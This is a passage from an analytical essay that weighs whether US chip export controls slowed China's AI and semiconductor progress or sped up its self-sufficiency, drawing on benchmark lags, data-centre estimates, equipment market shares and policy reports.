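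Epoch AI found a much larger gap in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared closed models with the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Timing may explain part of the difference from Raschka's result, because Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, were already reporting Epoch AI's finding on the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. A model can also be closer to the frontier in some skills than in others.

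The type of test seems to matter even more. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private results are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to public questions, which can also end up in the training data by accident. None of these methods covers models that American labs have built but not yet released.

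Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites the trend as an argument against the controls. It puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at two or three months, down from 12–14, and notes that the US was tightening its controls throughout. This is a fair objection to the view that the controls would keep Chinese models far behind, but it is weaker evidence that they helped China, because the gap might have closed faster without them. The trend is also less clear in the analysis of 17 benchmarks, where the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025.

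Chinese labs have also had help from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Wang wrote in November 2026 that this had for a while helped Chinese engineers stay close behind American labs. To the extent that it did, the small lag reflects continued access to American technology, the opposite of the self-sufficiency he forecast. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, listed a crackdown on distillation among the reasons the lag could reach nine months.

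### Which chips do Chinese labs use?

Training a large AI model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and one fault can interrupt them all. Running the trained model for users, called inference, requires fewer chips to work together, so weaker hardware and less mature software cause fewer problems.

Huawei has shown that training on Chinese chips is possible. In May 2025 it described Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model it had trained on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips, and reported results comparable to R1's. This is better evidence for Wang's forecast than anything DeepSeek had done by then, because Huawei used its own hardware. But Huawei knows its chips better than any customer does and has a commercial reason to make them work.

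DeepSeek had more trouble with Huawei's Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train R1's successor on them and could not complete a successful run, even with a team of Huawei engineers in its office. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. Wang had expected this kind of partnership with a domestic supplier, but it had not yet produced a chip that DeepSeek could use for training.

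Chinese labs also rent American chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put the foreign computing power that China uses remotely at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for the year. The 2027 forecast predates the November 2026 US rule against such rentals, so it may now be too high.

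American chips help Chinese models reach customers, too. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argued that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform to spread. Because a customer in Europe can run Kimi without Chinese chips, the popularity of Chinese models abroad has little bearing on Wang's forecast.

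### The gap in computing power

The US has received about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

The gap between China's largest data centres and America's is wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the biggest in China. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much electricity the computers could use, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales. They estimated that the site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power.

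On paper, Horinger has about 40 times the computing power of the cluster that trained V3, and all of it comes from Chinese-designed chips. China could therefore probably keep making good models even if it lost all access to Nvidia. But American labs now use much larger systems, and Chinese labs would find it hard to stay only a few months behind them.

Export controls are not the only cause of the shortage. Kyle Chan told the US House select committee on China that Chinese labs, especially startups, were short of both chips and capital. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Without controls, Chinese companies would have bought more Nvidia chips, but probably not as many as their American rivals.

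Wang has become more pessimistic about this gap. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, published on 12 November 2026, he wrote that American labs led by six to nine months and had about seven times as much computing power. He called China "severely compute-constrained because of American controls". He had once thought China was better placed to win in the long run if it could solve its chip shortage, but he had changed his mind over the past year. The gap in computing power was widening, and he expected Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. That would be 2036 at the earliest, five years after his 2021 forecast runs out. He did not withdraw the forecast, but on AI he now mainly describes the harm the controls do to China.

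Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares how two US policies would affect the gap in computing power. Under the looser policy, Chinese firms could rent chips from American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the US would stop smuggling and unlicensed rentals, and withdraw licences for Nvidia's H200. The table gives the computing power installed in the US in 2030 as a multiple of what Chinese firms could use.

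| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given growth in Chinese chip production, Chinese firms do better under the looser policy. But Wang argues that strict controls make fast growth more likely. If he is entirely right, production grows slowly under the looser policy and quickly under the stricter one. Chinese labs would then own more Chinese chips under the stricter policy, and Washington would have less power to cut them off, but American labs would have a fivefold lead in computing power in 2030 under either policy.

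## Did the controls cause the progress, or would it have come anyway?

Testing Wang's 2021 forecast requires comparing China's progress under the controls with the progress it would have made without them. Suppose, for example, that China's technological capability stands at 100 when the controls begin. Without controls, it grows by 10 percent a year. With them, it immediately drops to 80 because firms lose their best suppliers, then grows by 13 percent a year because firms and the state put more effort into domestic suppliers.

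| Years after the controls begin | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 |
| 5 | 161 | 147 |
| 8 | 214 | 213 |
| 10 | 259 | 272 |

The path with controls is still behind after five years, catches up early in the ninth year and is ahead after ten. The year-five figures therefore fit both the claim that the controls slowed China and the claim that they will eventually speed it up. A real observer would see only the right-hand column, so growth from 80 to 147 would look impressive even though China would have reached 161 without the controls.

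The result also depends on small differences in growth. If the controls raised growth to 12 percent instead of 13, the controlled path would need more than 12 years to catch up, and a ten-year forecast would fail. Even with 13 percent growth, a second drop of 20 percent at any time before the paths cross would delay the crossing to almost 17 years. A second drop is plausible, because Washington has tightened the controls several times since Wang made his forecast, most sharply in October 2022.

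Judging the forecast early requires estimating how much effort the controls added and how much they set China back. The evidence on effort is better.

### Did Chinese firms and officials change course?

The clearest case is YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips. In 2019 more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers began working full time to remove American technology from its supply chain, and the company partnered with Chinese toolmakers. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time. Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the campaign in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* and concludes that the company feared future controls. This is the reaction Wang described, although YMTC had heavy state backing, which makes it weaker evidence about private firms.

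Government spending also changed in 2019. Fuller (2021), in *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits*, dated the turning point to May of that year, when the US added Huawei to the Entity List. In 2018, the US had nearly bankrupted ZTE and put a 25 percent tariff on Chinese chips, but Fuller saw no new push for independence in response. The state's chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, had put only 4.2 percent of its first round into equipment and materials. In its second round, from July 2019, it planned to spend far more on equipment and to concentrate the money on fewer firms.

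CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* puts the turning point a year earlier, at the ZTE ban of April 2018. By July the science ministry's newspaper was running a series on 35 technologies that foreigners could cut off, seven of them in semiconductors. In November, Xi Jinping said that foreign restrictions were forcing China towards self-reliance.

The choice of date matters for Wang's argument. The US lifted the ZTE ban after about three months. If such a short ban convinced China's leaders, the later and harsher controls probably added less to their determination while hurting Chinese firms much more. In the example, that would mean a second drop with no further rise in growth.

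*Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on official thinking. It tracks how common two groups of terms were each month in 482,220 articles on technology and innovation that Chinese newspapers published between 2005 and 2021. Terms in the first group, which included "network security", became much more common after June 2013, when the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed how American technology companies had helped their government spy abroad. Use of the second group, which included "chokepoint" and "self-reliance", jumped in April 2018, the month of the ZTE ban, and again when the US added Huawei to the Entity List. Before 2018 only newspapers concerned with security had used this second group much, but the terms then spread to general, economic and industry papers.

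To check that this was more than rhetoric, the researchers also searched documents from the Communist Party's Central Committee, the legislature and the cabinet. References in these documents to chokepoints, and to a "whole-of-nation system" for coordinating research, also increased from 2018. Slow trends such as China's growing power do not easily explain such sudden changes. Xi's rise does not explain them well either, because the newspapers' vocabulary did not change when he took over in late 2012.

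The study is good evidence that US actions changed official thinking, but official newspapers reflect the views of the party-state, and Wang's argument was mainly about private firms. A research assistant picked the terms after reading People's Daily articles, so the selection may have favoured phrases that officials adopted later. The data also end before the controls of October 2022, and they measure words and institutions rather than chips. The Snowden result complicates Wang's comparison because it suggests that China had begun to turn away from American technology five years before the ZTE ban. After both shocks, Beijing also centralised its technology policy, an approach Wang expected to work badly.

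Equipment purchases are closer to what Wang was talking about. According to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls tightened, despite strong state support since 2014. Their share rose to 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales in China were often still growing, but much more slowly than if Chinese customers had not been replacing their products.

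This is the best evidence that the controls increased demand for Chinese equipment, but part of the jump in the Chinese share may come from a drop in foreign sales. Chinese chipmakers had been stockpiling foreign tools, and in July 2024 the heads of two foreign toolmakers, ASML and ASM, expected them to buy less while they used up the surplus. If factories bought $25 billion of Chinese tools and $75 billion of foreign ones, the Chinese share would be 25 percent. If foreign sales then fell to $46 billion, that share would rise to 35 percent without any growth in Chinese sales.

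The same CSIS paper reports that the 2025 share beat Beijing's target of 30 percent. But the target Allen lists was for equipment to make 14- to 20-nanometre chips, and the recent gains were probably in tools for older processes. Chinese factories could still buy many of those tools abroad. That fits Wang's view that fear of losing a supplier is enough to make a firm look for another. Government pressure and better Chinese products, which CSIS gives as reasons for the similar switch to Chinese-made chips, could also explain the gains.

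### What China was already trying to do

Beijing wanted independence in chips long before the controls. A 2006 plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and a 2015 roadmap called for Chinese firms to supply half of the equipment for 32- to 90-nanometre chips by 2020. The Big Fund started in 2014 with $21 billion and invested in the toolmaker AMEC a year later. Allen also cites $1.3 billion in state support for another toolmaker, Naura, but that money came in 2021, two years after Huawei's listing, so it cannot show what Beijing would have done without the controls.

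Wang disputed the results of these plans but not their ambition, and the small share of Chinese tools before the controls supports him. The old targets therefore weaken the claim by some critics of the controls that Washington started the drive for self-sufficiency more than they weaken Wang's claim that Washington made it more effective.

Allen's figures on research spending are a more direct challenge. He found that the combined spending of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers had grown very fast since 2015, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the controls had caused a boom, growth should have sped up. He suggests that the controls of 2018 to 2020 made China more determined but left its toolmakers free to get foreign parts and advice. The controls of 2022 and 2023 then cut off much of that help when determination was already near its peak.

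Allen presents this only as one plausible reading. Stockpiling of foreign tools may also have temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones, and percentage growth often slows as companies get bigger. His figures leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which do not publish their accounts. This is a serious gap because Wang expected the strongest reaction from Huawei.

China has also advanced fastest in industries that the US left alone. It dominates the production of solar cells and of the equipment for making them, which the US never put under export controls. Tesla's factory in Shanghai gets more than 95 percent of its parts locally, and its suppliers now sell to its Chinese rivals. Tesla became the kind of demanding customer that Wang hoped Huawei would be, without any sanctions. Until October 2022, foreign toolmakers could similarly help Chinese chipmakers improve by training engineers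 at advanced factories, and they sometimes helped develop new processes.

The comparison has limits, because solar cells are much simpler than chips. Wang told Smith in 2023 that Chinese firms do well where the science is mature and the difficulty lies in manufacturing, as with batteries, but struggle with products that combine many sciences, such as chips and aircraft. Allen draws a similar conclusion from an analysis by the research firm Bernstein, which found that the complexity of each part of the chip industry predicted China's progress in it better than the severity of the controls did. Wang could accept this and keep his forecast, because chips may be so hard to make that China would progress slowly with or without the controls, but slightly faster with them.

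Allen, who is answering critics of the controls in general, not Wang specifically, accepts that the controls made Chinese firms and officials want local equipment more. He objects that wanting the equipment does not produce it. Whether the controls caused the progress therefore depends on what they took away.

### What the controls cost, and how leaks reduced the cost

Without the controls, Huawei would probably be making its phone chips on TSMC's newest process today instead of SMIC's. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* treats Huawei's recovery as proof that controls will not stop China from innovating in the long run. The recovery shows that Huawei could survive, but its phone chips are almost certainly worse than they would have been without the controls. For Wang to be right about chips, the gains of SMIC and other suppliers must eventually outweigh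 such losses.

Those gains are harder to make when the US controls equipment as well as chips. Huawei gains customers when Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia's processors, but it cannot get enough of its own made if SMIC cannot buy the right machines. The controls also cover design software, and Fuller reported in 2021 that Chinese firms had sold only $77 million of it in 2019, a tenth of their home market. He also cited an estimate that a factory would give up a proven foreign supplier only if it expected a yield at least 10 percent better from a Chinese machine. A ban removes the factory's choice without improving the Chinese machine. Since 2022 the controls have also kept American components and expertise from Chinese toolmakers.

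China kept buying foreign machines in large quantities. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) estimated that a network of factories linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment that year, up from almost nothing in 2022. More than half of the equipment came from American companies. The strictest rules applied to named factories, so Chinese firms opened new ones that were not on the list, sometimes next door to listed ones. At SMIC, an overhead track carried wafers between a listed building and an unlisted one. Toolmakers also found gaps. Lam Research could not ship one advanced etching machine to China from the US, but it could legally sell it from Malaysia if no Americans were involved.

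This counts against Wang's explanation of China's progress, because chips made on American machines are not the work of domestic suppliers. But he forecast the effect of the controls as actually enforced, and his forecast may be most likely to come true if they are leaky. Leaky controls frighten Chinese firms into developing local suppliers but still leave them the foreign tools they need in the meantime. In the example, the drop would be smaller and the faster growth would remain. Allen makes the related point that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of a strict policy and few of its benefits.

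Patel and colleagues judged that the controls had slowed China, and wanted the US to tighten them. They also argued that selling tools to China helps it replace them sooner, because Chinese factories often place a domestic machine beside a foreign one, run the same experiments on both, and use the foreign machine's data to improve the domestic one. If this is common, then without the controls China would have had more foreign machines to learn from and might have progressed faster than Wang assumed.

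### A rival forecast from 2019

In October 2019 the US put eight Chinese technology companies, several of them leaders in AI, on the Entity List. William Carter and William Crumpler responded in CSIS's *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition* with nearly the opposite of Wang's forecast. They wrote that China would have pursued independence anyway. They expected China to bring its timetable forward, but thought this would have little effect on when it succeeded. Cutting firms off would not fix China's structural problems, above all its lack of skills that money alone could not buy. They thought China would need at least ten years to close the US lead in chip production.

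This forecast is as hard to score as Wang's. It also compares China with a hypothetical China without the controls, it has no end date, and "limited" is no more precise than "likely". A small effect is harder to detect than a large one. Both forecasts could come true, because a slight Chinese gain from the controls by 2031 would fit Wang's forecast and still be a limited effect.

Carter and Crumpler's 2019 forecast has been right about skills so far, since SMIC has not caught up, but their ten years do not end until 2029. They also noted that China was putting comparatively little effort into processors such as those used for AI, and this has changed. According to the CSIS paper on localisation, at least nine Chinese companies have each shipped, or taken orders for, more than 10,000 AI chips, and Alibaba has reportedly delivered over 100,000. The controls helped by giving these companies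 customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, but the AI boom would have drawn Chinese firms into the business anyway.

### Did Chinese firms want Nvidia's chips back?

Washington reopened some Nvidia sales to China in 2025 and 2026, which provides a rough test of whether the controls had given private Chinese firms the same interest in domestic chips that the state has. If they had, those firms should have hesitated to go back to Nvidia.

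The US restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the controls, in spring 2025 and allowed it again that summer. Chinese demand for Nvidia chips was strong before sales resumed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* cites an April 2025 news report that Chinese firms had ordered $16 billion worth of new Nvidia chips. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025) quotes former US officials as saying that Chinese labs had tried to buy the H20 in bulk after DeepSeek's breakthrough. In January 2026 the US eased its licensing policy for more advanced chips while imposing tariffs. Willkie's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) describes this combination as a new strategy to keep the American lead in computing power without giving up Chinese customers.

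Beijing then urged Chinese firms to avoid American AI chips "unless absolutely necessary" and was reportedly planning to cap imports of advanced ones, according to CSIS. A cap would be pointless if firms already preferred Chinese chips. According to a 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which cited the Financial Times, DeepSeek had earlier been using Huawei's chips at the Communist Party's insistence when its training attempt failed.

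In AI chips, then, state pressure was leading companies to buy Chinese products, which Wang had expected them to do out of self-interest. He had partly allowed for this when he told The Wire China that companies could be "convinced or compelled" to buy Chinese chips. But to the extent that Beijing has to compel them, the controls have not aligned their interests with the state's.

Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips is an imperfect test of whether the controls caused the progress. Firms that expected a ban had reason to order early, so some of the demand in 2025 was probably stockpiling in response to the controls. A company can also buy Nvidia's chips for its current model while helping Huawei improve its chips for a later one. Because Beijing intervened, nobody can tell how many H200s Chinese firms would have bought if they had been free to choose.

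Beijing's guidance may be a result of the controls, since they gave the government a much stronger argument for buying Chinese chips. If so, the controls are still speeding up the replacement of foreign chips, but through the state, which Wang considered bad at this kind of work.

The reopening also tested, in a limited way, the rollback that Wang had recommended in 2021. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, the Trump administration argued that a fixed limit on chip sales would hand the Chinese market to Huawei once Huawei could match it. This is close to Wang's reasoning. But Beijing's reaction suggests that the US cannot undo the effect of the controls simply by relaxing them. Allen had already argued that no change in US policy would persuade China to stop trying to replace American equipment.

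### Why the forecast does not settle the policy

Someone can accept Wang's forecast and still support the controls. In the invented example, China is less capable with controls than without them for the first eight years, but more capable by the end of the decade. Its year-end capabilities over the ten years add up to 1,665 with controls and 1,753 without. If the early years matter most for AI, the delay could be worth more to the US than the later loss.

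Many supporters defend the controls as a way to slow China down. CNAS's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025) calls them a "speed bump" and not a wall. The International Center for Law and Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* says their success depends mainly on whether AI transforms the world within two or three years or only after a decade or more. If it takes a decade or more, China may become self-sufficient in chips first, and the controls would have backfired. The controls can also speed up China's self-sufficiency in chips while delaying its progress in AI, because labs need computing power now and new chip factories take years to build. Wang's recent remarks about China's shortage of computing power are compatible with this.

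Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* accepts that the controls have delayed Chinese projects, but warns that the US may eventually face a stronger competitor. FDD (2025), a think tank that favours the controls, denies that the US must choose between slowing China now and slowing it later. It argues that legal sales of Nvidia chips, with full technical support, would train Chinese engineers and help China replace those chips sooner.

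One can also reject Wang's forecast and still oppose the controls because they harm the US. Allen compared the three largest American toolmakers' equipment sales in China with US exports of such equipment to China. Sales were worth 1.6 times as much as exports in 2021 and 3.1 times as much in 2024. Industry sources told him that much of this shift toward supplying China from other countries began as a legal way around rules that applied only to goods shipped from the US. The US therefore risks losing manufacturing jobs whether or not the controls help Chinese chipmakers.
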